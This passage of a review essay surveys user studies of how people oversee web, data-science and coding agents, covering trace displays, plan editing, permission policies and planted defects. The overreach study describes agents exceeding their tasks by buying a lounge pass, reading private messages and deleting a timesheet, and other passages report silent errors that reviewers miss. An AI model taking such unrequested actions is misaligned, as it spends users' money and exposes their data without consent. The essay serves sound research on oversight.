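This saves effort and works for errors that look odd. It fails for silent errors like the estimated youth price, because users won't open the trace unless they already suspect a problem, and only the trace would make them suspicious.

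Three participants had doubts about the agent's procedure but did not follow them up. One saw that it was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website, remarked that this rather defeated the point, and added, "I'm just gonna trust it." A better display of sources might not have helped this participant, who accepted the work despite noticing that the source was unofficial.

Participants varied widely in how much they checked, from a quick look at results as they came in to a review of the code and all the screenshots. Seven participants used the live browser view, seven used the screenshots and six used the text. Two asked the agent in the chat to verify its work, which is convenient but leaves the checking to the system that may have made the mistake.

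Nine of the twelve participants complained that the plans, reasoning text or screenshots were too long, repetitive or hard to connect to meaningful steps. This mattered most when they came back to a task they had left running. Eight wanted to leave tasks running, mainly because the agent was slow, and one said that watching it the whole time would defeat the purpose. But another found it hard to review a run after missing the moment when something happened. Four liked the step summaries, although a summary can omit that a price was an estimate.

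Some participants felt comfortable leaving the agent alone because of its safeguards. One was happy to let it run several tasks since "a lot of safeguards have been implemented". But those safeguards are meant to stop irreversible or harmful actions, so a user who waits for an approval request before paying attention would get no alert about the most common mistake in the aquarium task, which was estimating a ticket price.

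### When participants and researchers disagree about an error

One participant saw that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes and decided this was "probably good enough". The researchers classed the list as acceptable, along with three others that were incomplete but came from a reasonable search of the site. If they had applied the word "all" in the instructions strictly, they would have counted nine of the ten finished lists as wrong instead of five.

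Participants also changed what they wanted during the task. Five added dishes or made similar changes after seeing the options, and three asked for a different format from the one in the original request. When the restaurant's website had technical problems, another participant had the agent compare several vendors in a table. The researchers adjusted the standard of correctness to match these changes. This is fairer than holding participants to an instruction they had abandoned, but two people could get different scores for the same result.

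Better planning would prevent some of these disputes. Seven participants edited the plan before the run, usually to add preferences, and six wanted the agent to ask more clarifying questions. But nobody can anticipate every choice a website will require, and several participants already found the approval requests excessive. They especially disliked having to approve a new plan after requesting the change themselves. Four wanted to suggest an alternative when the agent asked for approval, instead of only accepting or rejecting the action.

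### How far twelve participants and three tasks can go

A wrong result meant that the agent had made a mistake and the participant had not fixed it. The researchers counted only these final results. Some of the eight correct pizza orders may have been correct from the start, while others may have contained errors that participants fixed. The overall detection rate can't be calculated without knowing how many mistakes the agent made. The study also has no false alarm rate, which is needed to separate participants' sensitivity from their criterion.

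Even the rates it does provide are very uncertain. If the twelve aquarium attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true error rate, given ten wrong results, would be about 52% to 98%. For noticing the estimated youth price, which happened in three of six cases, the interval is 12% to 88%. These intervals apply only to one question about one aquarium. The researchers designed the tasks to sometimes cause errors and to trigger Magentic-UI's requests for help, so the totals are weak evidence of how often an ordinary request would go wrong.

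The differences between the tasks are suggestive but have several possible explanations. People may do better with a pizza order because they can see the result in the cart, or the agent may have made fewer mistakes with it. The study also can't show how much harm came from running three tasks at once, because nobody did them one at a time.

The study also doesn't show whether people would do better or worse at home. These participants worked in technology and knew about agents, and a researcher was listening to them think aloud, which probably encouraged them to check. But they were using the interface for the first time and had not chosen the three tasks. Someone about to spend their own money on annual passes might check the youth price more carefully.

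## Experiments comparing displays of a finished run

Most participants in the live study found Magentic-UI's trace too long, too repetitive or hard to follow. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed shorter displays and ran two more studies to see whether people caught more errors with them. In both studies, participants reviewed finished runs, so they could judge the agent's answer but not redirect the agent.

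### Flowchart, Citation and Specification

The researchers began with three displays that differ in how much of the agent's process they show.

The *Flowchart* shows the most information. Each box is an important action, arrows show the order, and a frame around several boxes marks repeated work, such as looking up reviews for six different hikes. Clicking an action opens the matching screenshot.

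The *Citation* display is a short text that explains the answer, the reasons for it and how the agent got there. Underlined names and actions link to screenshots.

The *Specification* display is mainly about the result. It has a checklist of requirements the answer must meet and a list of assumptions the agent made that could have changed the answer. For the price of a train on a Friday, one requirement is that the agent filtered the search to Fridays. For the price of a museum membership, one assumption might be that the user won't bring guests.

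All three displays came with screenshots on which the researchers had highlighted the relevant parts by hand, and the full Magentic-UI trace was always available alongside. Twelve participants, eight of them from the live study, saw the request and the agent's answer, decided whether the answer was correct, and wrote down why. They could also say there was not enough information to tell. Each display had three tasks, two with a wrong answer and one with a right answer.

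| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on wrong answers | 39% (9 of 23) | 52% (12 of 23) | 65% (15 of 23) |
| Accuracy on right answers | 92% (11 of 12) | 83% (10 of 12) | 100% (12 of 12) |
| Average time on wrong answers | 427 s | 294 s | 542 s |
| Average time on right answers | 320 s | 574 s | 492 s |

(The counts are a reconstruction from the published percentages, which imply that one judgement of a wrong answer is missing for each display.)

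These results seem to favour the Specification, but each display had its own tasks, so the tasks may explain the difference. One wrong answer in the Specification set was that no gym within 200 metres of Tompkins Square Park in New York offers classes before 7 am. People might doubt that answer with any display. One wrong answer in the Flowchart set was a link to the wrong dog genome files, which looks as plausible as the right link unless you are a geneticist. The times also suggest that the tasks mattered a lot. With the Citation display, people spent almost twice as long on the right answer as on the wrong ones, while with the other two displays they spent longer on the wrong ones.

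The scoring differed between displays too. During the study, the researchers realised that "insufficient information" was a reasonable response to some tasks, and they decided before the analysis where to count it as correct. They accepted it for both wrong answers in the Citation set, but for only one of the two in each of the other sets. They also accepted it for the right answer in the Flowchart set, so the 92% for that set doesn't give a false alarm rate.

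Nobody did the tasks with the ordinary Magentic-UI display alone, so the study can't show whether any of the three improved on it. Using the Specification may also take longer than doing the task by hand. People took almost nine minutes per task with it, including the time they spent thinking aloud and typing their reasons. They had estimated beforehand that those tasks would take them about seven minutes by hand, although the scale stopped at "10+", so some of them may have had a longer time in mind.

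On average, participants preferred the Specification most and the original Magentic-UI display least. But the eight who also ranked the displays by how well each would support checking put Magentic-UI first, because it had the most detail.

### The controlled study

For the next study, the researchers combined the most promising features into a new display. It keeps the Magentic-UI trace and adds highlights, a short Citation-style summary, and a list of requirements and assumptions. A green check mark means the agent met a requirement, a yellow question mark means it is unknown whether it did, and a red cross means the evidence contradicts the requirement. Clicking an item shows the relevant text and screenshot, and another icon opens the original website.

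Twelve new participants compared this display with a copy of the ordinary one. With each display, they reviewed two wrong outputs and two correct ones, and the researchers balanced the order and the pairing of tasks with displays. The outputs came from real runs with GPT-5, which is newer than the GPT-4o used in the previous study. Participants could use a web browser. A timer turned red after five minutes, but they could keep going. They had to answer yes or no and then rate their confidence from 1 ("not at all confident") to 7 ("extremely confident").

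Accuracy was 72.9% with the ordinary display and 77.1% with the new one (g = 0.18, 95% interval −0.52 to 0.94). The paper doesn't give detection and false alarm rates, but they can be reconstructed from its averages. There were 48 judgements per display, so people were right 35 times with the ordinary display and 37 times with the new one. With the new display, nobody rejected a correct output, so people accepted all 24 correct outputs and caught 13 errors. With the ordinary display, the confidence ratings for rejected correct outputs had a mean of 1.50 and a standard deviation of 0.71, which fits exactly two ratings, a 1 and a 2. People therefore rejected two correct outputs, accepted the other 22, and again caught 13 errors.

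| Reconstructed from the published averages | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct outputs rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| d′, with the log-linear correction | 1.38 | 2.15 |
| c, with the log-linear correction | +0.59 | +0.98 |

The detection rate was 54% with both displays. The whole gain in accuracy came from two false alarms that occurred only with the ordinary display, and the participants who raised them had almost no confidence in them. If two false alarms were distributed at random among the 48 correct outputs, both would be on the ordinary display about a quarter of the time.

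The apparently large rise in d′ comes from the same two judgements. The values also pool responses from twelve people, who may have used different criteria. With both displays, participants leaned towards accepting outputs, and about a third of the outputs they accepted were wrong.

The identical counts don't show that the displays are equally good, because the sample is small. The 95% interval for 13 of 24 is about 35% to 72%, and the results are consistent with the new display raising or lowering the detection rate by as much as about 26 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 54% to 70%, researchers would need about 140 wrong outputs per display, and more if each person judges several of them.

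The new display may have saved time. People who caught an error took an average of 271 seconds with the ordinary display and 230 with the new one. This is a medium effect (g = −0.65), but its interval (−1.54 to 0.12) includes zero. Across all outputs, the time saved was only about 12 seconds.

### More confidence in the errors they missed

The displays differed most clearly in how confident participants were when they accepted a wrong output. Their average confidence was 3.64 out of 7 with the ordinary display (between "somewhat" and "moderately" confident) and 4.82 with the new one (nearly "quite confident"). The effect size was g = 0.85, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.88.

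Confidence in the correct outputs that participants accepted did not rise, averaging 5.05 with the ordinary display and 4.71 with the new one. Participants using the ordinary display felt noticeably less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones. They felt about equally sure of both with the new display, so their confidence no longer helped them recognize possible mistakes.

This evidence is thin. It compares 11 missed errors with 11 others, and of the study's nine effect sizes, it is the only one whose interval excludes zero, and only barely. The rating comes from a single question on a seven-point scale. But the result is worrying for designers of such displays, because users would probably rate the new display as an improvement. Participants found it easier to navigate and were more confident overall.

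### Why people missed the errors

In the study of the three displays, six of the twelve participants accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One said they might have followed a similar process themselves. A reasonable process is weak evidence that the answer is right, because an agent can follow a sensible plan and still carry out a step badly. In the Lyon booking, "search for hotels, compare the rooms, book one" describes both the right booking and the wrong one.

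People also used the process to catch errors, so removing it from the display wouldn't solve this problem. One participant noticed that the agent had never checked whether the people recommending a hike had children, which the request required. A flowchart can reveal a missing step like this one, but it is less useful when the agent did the step wrong. Some participants also found the Specification disorienting because it was so detached from what the agent had done, and they went back to the full trace more often with it than with the other displays.

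Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green check marks may also have contributed to the higher confidence, but they did not test a version without the marks. The checklist repeated the agent's claims even when they were wrong. If the Lyon trace had claimed that the room had free cancellation, the user would have seen a green check mark beside the requirement the agent had missed. One participant disliked that the marks were all-or-nothing and made the system seem completely certain.

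*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) offers some evidence that a display can be too reassuring. Participants looked for flaws in an AI's displayed reasoning and noticed fewer when the tone was confident, especially when the flaw was an omission. Their reported trust hardly changed. In the Microsoft study, by contrast, confidence rose and detection stayed the same. Together, the studies suggest that people's ratings of trust or confidence are a poor guide to how many errors they catch.

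People also tended to check what was easy to check. Nine of the twelve participants in the controlled study checked things like calculations, and four checked whether the screenshots matched the text, while missing errors elsewhere. One task was to find the members of Apple's board who did not hold top executive jobs at their companies when they joined. The agent named only Susan Wagner, but the expected answer also included Wanda Austin and Ronald Sugar. Checking Wagner's career would only confirm that the agent was right about her, so a user has to look up the other directors to discover the error. In another task, the agent reported that no film met the user's criteria, although *Nosferatu the Vampyre* did. One participant said they could check whether certain facts were right, but not whether the search was complete.

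The browser may also have hidden a real difference between the displays. Many participants used it to do the task themselves, which made them much less dependent on the display, and the researchers note that this may have evened out performance. Several participants wouldn't do this much checking in everyday life, especially when little was at stake. A better display might therefore matter more outside the study, or people might rely on the check marks alone.

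### HANSEL: evidence the user can interact with

In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) built a display that lets people continue from where the agent left off. They had found that agents took about 12 steps on average in 96 recorded web runs, and that only about three of those steps were evidence for the answer. The rest were page loads, dead ends and failed attempts.

HANSEL uses a language model to select the web pages that the answer depends on and reopens them as live pages, with the agent's searches and filters still in place and the relevant parts highlighted in red. If the agent searched for apartments in Highland Park instead of Detroit, the user can see the wrong location, change it and get the right results without starting over. Unlike the annotations in the Microsoft studies, HANSEL's come from working software. It found 86% of the pages that human annotators had marked as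 evidence, and 80% of the pages it selected were ones they had marked.

Fourteen people from a research university used HANSEL for four tasks and a chat-style display for four others. The chat display showed the agent's answer and links to its sources. Both displays included the step-by-step trace. Half of the agent's answers were wrong, and participants had five minutes per task to submit the correct answer, by accepting the agent's or replacing it. This test is stricter than the Microsoft test because someone who noticed an error but couldn't fix it would still fail.

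When the agent's answer was wrong, participants submitted the correct answer in 60.7% of cases (17 of 28) with the chat display and 67.9% (19 of 28) with HANSEL. When the agent's answer was right, they did so in 89.3% (25 of 28) and 96.4% (27 of 28). Overall accuracy was 75.0% with the chat display and 82.1% with HANSEL, but the difference was not statistically significant. A rough 95% interval for HANSEL's effect on accuracy when the agent was wrong runs from 17 percentage points worse to 30 points better.

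Participants who got the answer right were faster with HANSEL, taking 130 seconds on average compared with 168 with the chat display, and they reported less effort. In the recordings, people using the chat display often repeated the agent's steps in their own browser, which helps explain the difference. In 10 of the 42 successful cases with the chat display, they went straight to the browser without looking at the agent's work. With HANSEL, they completed half of the successful cases without leaving the interface.

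Confidence also rose, from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7, much more than accuracy did. Zhang and colleagues don't report confidence separately for right and wrong submissions, so it isn't clear whether people also became more confident in their mistakes. But some participants mainly checked that the agent had taken the expected actions, and accepted its answer without checking whether those actions were correct. This is similar to the "reasonable process" problem in the Microsoft studies.

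In both studies, people worked faster and felt more confident with the new display, but accuracy did not clearly change in either. The small improvement in accuracy with HANSEL could be due to chance, or it could be real and come from the kinds of errors in the tasks. A wrong location or a missing filter is visible on the page where the agent made the mistake, and HANSEL takes the user to that page. Apple's two missing directors would be harder to find this way, because the agent's evidence could look complete without them.

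### MUSE: warnings about a data-science agent

*MUSE* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like a much larger benefit. MUSE is an interface for agents that analyse data, for example to predict which customers will cancel a subscription. It summarises the agent's work at five levels of detail, from a step's title down to the code. A separate language model attaches warnings to suspicious steps. The user can ask why a warning appeared, choose a suggested repair, or have MUSE write a script to check a result.

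The MUSE study had fifteen participants, split into three groups of five. One group saw the agent's raw logs. Another used a display modelled on *DiLLS* (Sheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which summarises a run in three layers: the overall activity, the actions within it and the individual operations. The study's version of this display also had warnings like MUSE's, but no built-in way to act on them. The last group used MUSE. Each person had 30 minutes to complete each of two prediction tasks with the agent.

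| | Raw logs | DiLLS-style display | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful tasks | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average time per task | 26 min | 19 min | 17 min |
| Warnings fixed, on average | no warnings | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Confidence in the result (1–7) | 4.20 | 2.60 | 5.80 |

A task counted as successful if the participant finished with a working analysis and the researchers found no mistakes in how it prepared the data or trained and tested the model. Like the results of the live Magentic-UI study, this measures what the person and the agent achieved together, not how many errors the person noticed.

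The success rates may reflect speed more than error catching. All seven failures, including the five with raw logs, came from people who used the full 30 minutes, so nobody finished early with a faulty analysis. The five failures with raw logs came from only three people, none of whom counted as an expert. With ten tasks per group, the gap between nine successes and five could be chance (p ≈ 0.14 by Fisher's exact test, which ignores that each person did two tasks).

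Even if the gap is real, summaries, warnings or both could have caused it, because the groups that did better had both features and the other group had neither. The comparison between MUSE and the DiLLS-style display is cleaner. MUSE's users fixed more than three times as many warnings, a statistically significant difference, yet the success rate was 90% in both groups. Many of the warnings may have been about things that didn't determine whether the analysis was acceptable. More than half were about unchecked assumptions the agent made about the data's structure, which are risky but not always wrong. The study doesn't report a false alarm rate for the warnings, so users may have spent some time fixing things that were already correct.

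Confidence didn't match success here either. People with raw logs were more confident than people with the DiLLS-style display, although they succeeded far less often. Perhaps the warnings made users of the DiLLS-style display doubt work that was good enough, and they had no easy way to settle the doubt. MUSE's users had the same kind of warnings but also had buttons to act on them, and they were the most confident of all.

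So MUSE doesn't contradict the Microsoft result. Its users supervised a running agent, which they could question and send back to work. A second model also checked independently for problems, whereas the check marks in the Microsoft study repeated the agent's own account. That second difference may matter more, because an independent check can warn users about errors they had no reason to suspect, including errors the agent didn't detect and so couldn't report in its own summary.

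### Finding information and finding errors

A display can make a trace much easier to understand without helping people find errors. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) asked eight people 14 or 15 questions about each of two recorded runs, such as how the agent had spent its time and what files it had made. With the new display, people took 90 seconds per question instead of 145 and answered 93% correctly instead of 80%, although one very low score with the old display accounts for part of the accuracy gap. But participants knew from each question what to look for, and they also got guidance on where to find it. A user checking an agent's work has to work out what to look for without that help.

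In some settings, though, rearranging the same content does seem to help people catch errors. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, had 125 students check step-by-step solutions to school maths problems. Those who read plain text judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly, while those who could step through colour-coded text, pseudo-code or a diagram judged between 80.6% and 85.6% correctly. Nine of every ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, and a display could have raised scores just by making students more suspicious. But students also had to identify the faulty step, which suspicion alone would not have helped them do. They identified it 66.1% of the time with plain text and 85.2% with the diagram.

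The crucial difference is whether the display can include the evidence needed to find the error. In a maths solution, the problem and every step are on the screen, so a careful student has everything she needs. In a web task, the evidence may be on a page the agent never opened, so rearranging the trace won't reveal it.

A display could at least make such gaps visible. Participants in the Microsoft studies wanted to see what the agent had looked for and not found, and which sources it had ignored. In one of Zhang and colleagues' recordings, someone asked for the wheelchair-accessible bar closest to the Mummers Museum in Philadelphia, and the agent answered from memory instead of from a web page it had visited. HANSEL would have no evidence pages to show for that answer, which should prompt the user to check it.

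## Experiments on catching and correcting errors while the agent runs

Unlike someone reviewing a finished run, a user who is present while the agent works may be able to stop a wrong click or change the plan so that the agent never attempts it. An experiment that only counts good and bad outcomes can't separate these two benefits.

### Preventing problems and correcting them

Chen, Zhang and colleagues separated them in their experiment with 48 people on the live web. They compared four oversight strategies, which they describe along two dimensions. *Delegation structure* is how the person hands work to the agent. In the Lyon example, the user could hand over the whole booking at once, agree on a plan first, or hand over one step at a time. *Engagement level* is how involved she stays afterwards. After agreeing on a plan, she could watch every click or do something else until the agent asked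 for her.

The choice of strategy more reliably affected how many problematic actions users faced than how well they corrected the ones they could see. With plan-based strategies, the agent took problematic actions less often, but users' success at intervening did not improve as much.

Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose researchers observe 100 runs under each of three conditions, with at most one problematic action per run:

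| | Ordinary display | Better planning | Better warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problematic actions | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Corrected by the user | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Share corrected | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Left uncorrected | 20 | 10 | 10 |

Better planning and better warnings each halve the number of uncorrected problems, but only the warnings make the user better at dealing with a problem once it occurs. With better planning, she still misses half of the problems that occur, which will matter if a website changes or she gives the agent a task that is harder to plan. Chen, Zhang and colleagues' result is closer to the "better planning" column.

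The share of problems that users correct can fall even when users are just as careful. Suppose that 40 problems occur under the ordinary display, 20 obvious and 20 subtle, and that users correct 16 of the obvious ones and 4 of the subtle ones. If planning prevents all the obvious problems, users will correct only 4 of the remaining 20, or 20% instead of 50%. They are still better off, because 16 problems go uncorrected instead of 20. Preventing problems also leaves researchers with fewer cases in which to measure correction, so a real improvement in correction is harder to detect.

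In the qualitative part of the study, whether people intervened depended partly on the controls they had and partly on whether they could recognise when a risky moment needed their judgement. No strategy was best on every subjective measure. The clearest differences were in trust, and they depended on the context.

### Flawed plans that looked sound

People can only use an agent's plan to prevent problems if they can spot a bad plan. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether they can, with 248 people recruited online. Each worked through six everyday tasks with an agent in a simulated environment. The agent first wrote a numbered plan and then turned each main step into one action, such as a bank transfer.

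The researchers varied whether people could edit the plan and whether they could check each action before it ran, which gave four groups of 60 to 64 people. People who checked actions could let an action proceed, send the agent feedback, or choose a different action themselves. The other two groups had to accept whatever the agent did.

Three of the plans had flaws, all of them easy to overlook:

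- For a currency exchange, the user wanted to buy €10,000 and sell $5,000. The plan listed both trades, but under a single main step. Since the agent takes only one action per main step, it bought the euros and never sold the dollars.
- For a credit card repayment, the user gave only the last five digits of the card, and the plan had no step for looking up the full number.
- For a television repair, the plan ended with an extra step, telling the user about the appointment, that matched none of the actions available to the agent. In the researchers' example run, the agent requested the repair twice.

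Users could spot the flaw in the currency plan only by remembering a rule from the tutorial about how the agent reads plans, because the plan covered everything in the request.

The researchers asked everyone whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. In the two groups that couldn't edit plans, everybody saw the same ones, so their answers can be used to calculate a detection rate and a false alarm rate. On average, about 13% of people in these groups said they did not trust the plan, both for the three flawed plans and for the three sound ones. By this measure, d′ is roughly zero and the criterion is about +1.1, meaning that people accepted nearly every plan and were about as likely to object to a sound plan as to a flawed one.

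That calculation slightly understates how well participants judged the plans. The agent completed the card repayment correctly in 78% of cases despite the flaw in its plan, so trusting that plan was reasonable. The flawed plans were also all for tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the flaws from that of the type of task. But the currency plan failed every time in these two groups, and only about 16% of participants distrusted it.

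More people noticed the error once the agent had acted. About 46% of the same people said they did not trust the execution of the currency task, perhaps because a trade missing from the agent's actions is easier to see than a badly numbered plan. Of the 64 people who could check actions but not edit the plan, 44% detected the error, but none completed both trades. The interface let them change an action but not add one, so even those who noticed the missing trade could not add it.

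The table gives the share of tasks that ended with a correct result:

| Task | Plan | Agent alone | User checks actions | User edits plan | User does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Card repayment | Flawed | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Television repair | Flawed | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarms | Sound | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flights | Sound | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
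| Trip to Japan | Sound | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Editing corrected some currency exchanges, and about 14 of the 121 people who could edit the plan ended up with both trades. Most people did edit, with 104 of the 121 changing at least one plan, so a general reluctance to edit doesn't explain the small number. Fixing the currency plan required splitting a step, an edit people made only 126 times, compared with 394 deletions.

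Editing also made some results worse. The alarm plan was correct from the start, and 92% of the tasks succeeded when people could not edit it, compared with 78% when they could. This drop would not have shown up in a study that planted an error in every plan.

Checking actions helped most with the trip to Japan, where the plan was fine but the agent usually selected an itinerary that didn't match the request. When people could check each action, about 23% of the trips ended correctly, compared with about 5% when they couldn't. More than three quarters of the people who could reject the itinerary still ended up with a wrong result. To notice the mismatch, they had to compare the agent's choice with a request that named seven attractions, one of them for a particular date.

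The gains and losses nearly cancelled out, and average success did not differ significantly between the groups. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite earlier systems, including Magentic-UI, in which people and agents together did better than agents alone. The results from He and colleagues suggest that this advantage depends heavily on whether people can see and fix the kinds of errors the agent makes.

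Involvement didn't make trust more accurate either. Trust in execution was *calibrated*, meaning that people trusted a correct result or distrusted a wrong one, 64% to 66% of the time in all four groups. People who were more inclined to trust automation, or who had more experience with automatic assistants, were slightly worse calibrated. Involvement in planning and execution also took more mental effort and lowered people's confidence. Lower confidence would be useful if it applied mainly to wrong results, but there is no sign of that in the calibration figures.

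The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which was far weaker than current models, so its failure rates are out of date. The experiment is still useful as evidence of how people respond to a tidy plan with a flaw in it. It also gives a reason not to rely on plans alone, since 235 of the 717 tasks with a top-rated plan still ended wrong. The agent filled in a wrong value in about half of these and failed to produce a valid action in most of the others.

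### Approval, automated review and standing rules

Many agents, including Magentic-UI, ask the user to approve particular actions during the run. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* compares three ways of deciding which actions go ahead. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the agent's actions went beyond the user's requests (*overreach*), including buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

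One group approved or denied each of the 18 actions. For a second group, a language model had already reviewed the actions, let 8 of them run and sent the other 10 to the user. A third group set rules before the day began, choosing whether the agent should act automatically, ask first or never act in each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

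| | Approve every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time on decisions | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Nearly all the necessary actions went through. The completion rate was 94% with approval of every action and 97% with automated review. With standing rules, "never" rules blocked only 11 of 385 necessary actions.

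The group that had to approve or deny every action provides the cleanest measure of detection, because there is a decision for each one. Participants denied 142 of 238 overreach actions and about 22 of 374 necessary ones. They told the two kinds apart fairly well (d′ of about 1.8) but leaned towards approving (criterion of about +0.7). They spent about 8 seconds on each decision.

Standing rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action (95% interval 8 to 32). They also blocked about 15 points less than automated review, but that difference was not reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons. Some people in the standing-rules group joined after random assignment had ended. Among those recruited before then, the result was similar: standing rules blocked 25 points less than approval of every action.

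Protection was weaker mainly because people rarely used the rules to decide anything in advance. They chose "ask first" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most overreach came back to them as approval requests. They approved 133 of these 199 requests, or 67%, compared with 40% in the group that was asked about every action. Only 15 overreach actions ran automatically because a rule allowed them.

The difference between 67% and 40% exaggerates how much more permissive people became. Someone who chose "never" for private information saw no requests to read private messages, so the requests went to people who were already less opposed. But this can't explain the gap in the table, because the 39.6% includes everything that "never" rules blocked. The experiment doesn't show why standing rules did worse. Perhaps people who had just written their own rules felt they had already dealt with the risk. Their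 ratings showed no such effect, though, and people reported about the same high level of control under all three designs.

In the automated-review group, the model sent all 7 overreach actions to the user, so a person approved every one that went through. A better reviewing model could have sent these users fewer requests about necessary actions, but it could not have prevented more overreach unless it could also block actions itself.

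Standing rules saved little time. People who used them faced 7 fewer requests than those who approved everything, but spent about half a minute writing the rules. After adjustment, their total time was about 13 seconds shorter, with an interval from 46 seconds shorter to 21 seconds longer. The saving could grow over weeks of use, since people write the rules only once.

Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. The study counts an action as overreach if the assigned task did not call for it, whether or not the participant minded. Of the 34 people who were asked to approve each action, 30 let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, and many of them probably thought the call was helpful. Excluding it raises this group's detection rate from 60% to 68%. At the other extreme, only 7 of the 34 allowed a public post about the user's travels.

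People also sometimes approved actions that contradicted their earlier answers. Before the simulated day, they answered questions about examples similar to the actions that came later. In the standing-rules group, 56 requests for overreach matched an example to which the person had answered "never", and people approved 24 of them. Some may have changed their minds when they saw that the insurance cost only $12, and others may have clicked without thinking. Both look the same in the data. The money and messages were also simulated.

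### Why people step in

Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, studied when people step in without being asked, whereas participants in the permission experiment had to respond to requests. Twenty people each used an agent called CowPilot for 20 tasks on real websites, 10 chosen by the researchers and 10 by the participant, for a total of 400 runs. They could pause the agent at any step, take over and hand control back.

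People stepped in for three broad reasons. The first was to correct errors, such as when the agent set a location filter before finishing the product search, or got stuck repeating the same action. The second was to express a preference they hadn't specified. Some people realised they hadn't told the agent which brand of toothpaste they wanted only when it was about to choose one. The third was to help with things the agent handled badly, such as captchas and drop-down menus. Some people also took over before anything had gone wrong because they feared a mistake they couldn't undo.

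The researchers grouped participants into four styles by how often they intervened, how much they did, how late in the run they stepped in and whether they gave control back. "Hands-off" users made no interventions in the data. "Takeover" users intervened rarely and late, and tended to finish the task themselves. "Hands-on" users intervened often and alternated with the agent. "Collaborative" users made short, early interventions and nearly always gave control back.

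These styles don't show how vigilant users were, because the number of times a user intervenes doesn't show what share of the agent's errors they detected. Suppose one user intervenes ten times: three times for captchas, three times to change her mind and four times to fix errors. If the agent made 16 errors, she corrected a quarter of them, and she may have noticed others that she let pass. A second user never intervenes. His agent may have made no errors, or he may have missed every one. To calculate a detection rate, researchers would need to know how many errors each agent made and which interventions were responses to them.

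The way Guo and colleagues count interventions adds to the problem. They define an intervention as an unbroken stretch of steps taken by the person, so fixing three errors before handing back control counts as one, and pausing to inspect a page before letting the agent continue doesn't count at all. People took 1.6 steps per run on the researchers' tasks and 0.9 on their own tasks. The difference could mean that the agent made fewer errors on people's own tasks, those tasks were simpler, or people checked them less.

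The researchers also trained language models to predict when a user would step in, so the agent could ask for help at those moments. Their best model predicted 85.3% of steps correctly. A rule that always predicts no intervention had the same accuracy, because people stepped in at only about one step in seven, but the model identified some of the interventions and the rule identified none. Sixteen people then tried an agent that used such predictions, and their average rating was 36.8% higher than the original agent's.

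This may make an agent more pleasant to use, but the models were trained on what people did, including what they failed to notice. If users never step in when an agent estimates a ticket price, a model trained on their behaviour will learn that the agent should carry on at that point. Silent errors are the most likely to be missing from the training data, so an agent that asks only when users would have stepped in anyway could leave the hardest errors uncorrected.

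### Live runs and finished runs

Only a live run can show whether people's corrections work. In the currency exchange, a review of the finished run could have shown how many people noticed that a trade was missing, but not that the interface gave some of them no way to add it. It also could not have shown that people would spoil a correct alarm plan. Reviewers of finished runs also can't see the problems that good planning prevented.

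People who can edit an agent's work during a run change the material they are being tested on. In the experiment by He and colleagues, the detection rate for flawed plans comes only from people who could not edit them. In the other groups, participants counted as calibrated if they either repaired a plan and then trusted it or left it flawed and distrusted it. Studies of finished runs avoid this problem because participants cannot alter the work before judging it.

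In the permission experiment, everyone supervised the same 18 actions. One group had to approve or deny each action before it took effect, so the results give both a detection rate and a false alarm rate for that group. But because the script was fixed, a participant who denied the travel insurance could not see whether a real agent would have tried again with a different insurer.

Researchers could learn more about why users miss errors in a live study by recording each run and showing it to a second group afterwards. If the reviewers catch an error that the original user missed, the evidence was in the trace, and the user may have had too little time or been looking elsewhere. If the reviewers miss it too, more time would probably not have helped, and the display or the trace needs to change.

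## A controlled study with defects planted in a coding agent's work

In October 2026, Dissanayake and colleagues studied why people miss an agent's errors. They planted silent defects in a coding agent's code, recorded every check that 36 people made, and worked out whether each check could have revealed the defect. People fixed 28 of 71 defects (39%). Most people who missed a defect had done some checks of their own, but usually none that could have exposed it.

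The researchers first interviewed twelve people about how they use AI assistants. Interviewees often assumed an output was fine if it visibly worked, and said failures made them start checking again. The experiment tested both observations.

### Correct code, silent defects and visible failures

Each participant used the agent to write six short Python functions a gym might need, such as one to add up members' charges or one to manage a waiting list. The screen had a brief with all the requirements, a code editor, a chat with the agent and an area where participants could run the code on inputs they chose. The agent edited the file directly.

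Participants could also run a set of automatic checks, but they could not see what the checks tested. The function had to pass before they could submit it. Participants were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality, so a pass did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

The agent's code was correct, silently defective or visibly broken. The silent defects violated a less obvious requirement or appeared only in unusual cases. When the code failed the checks, the participant received a comment describing the problem.

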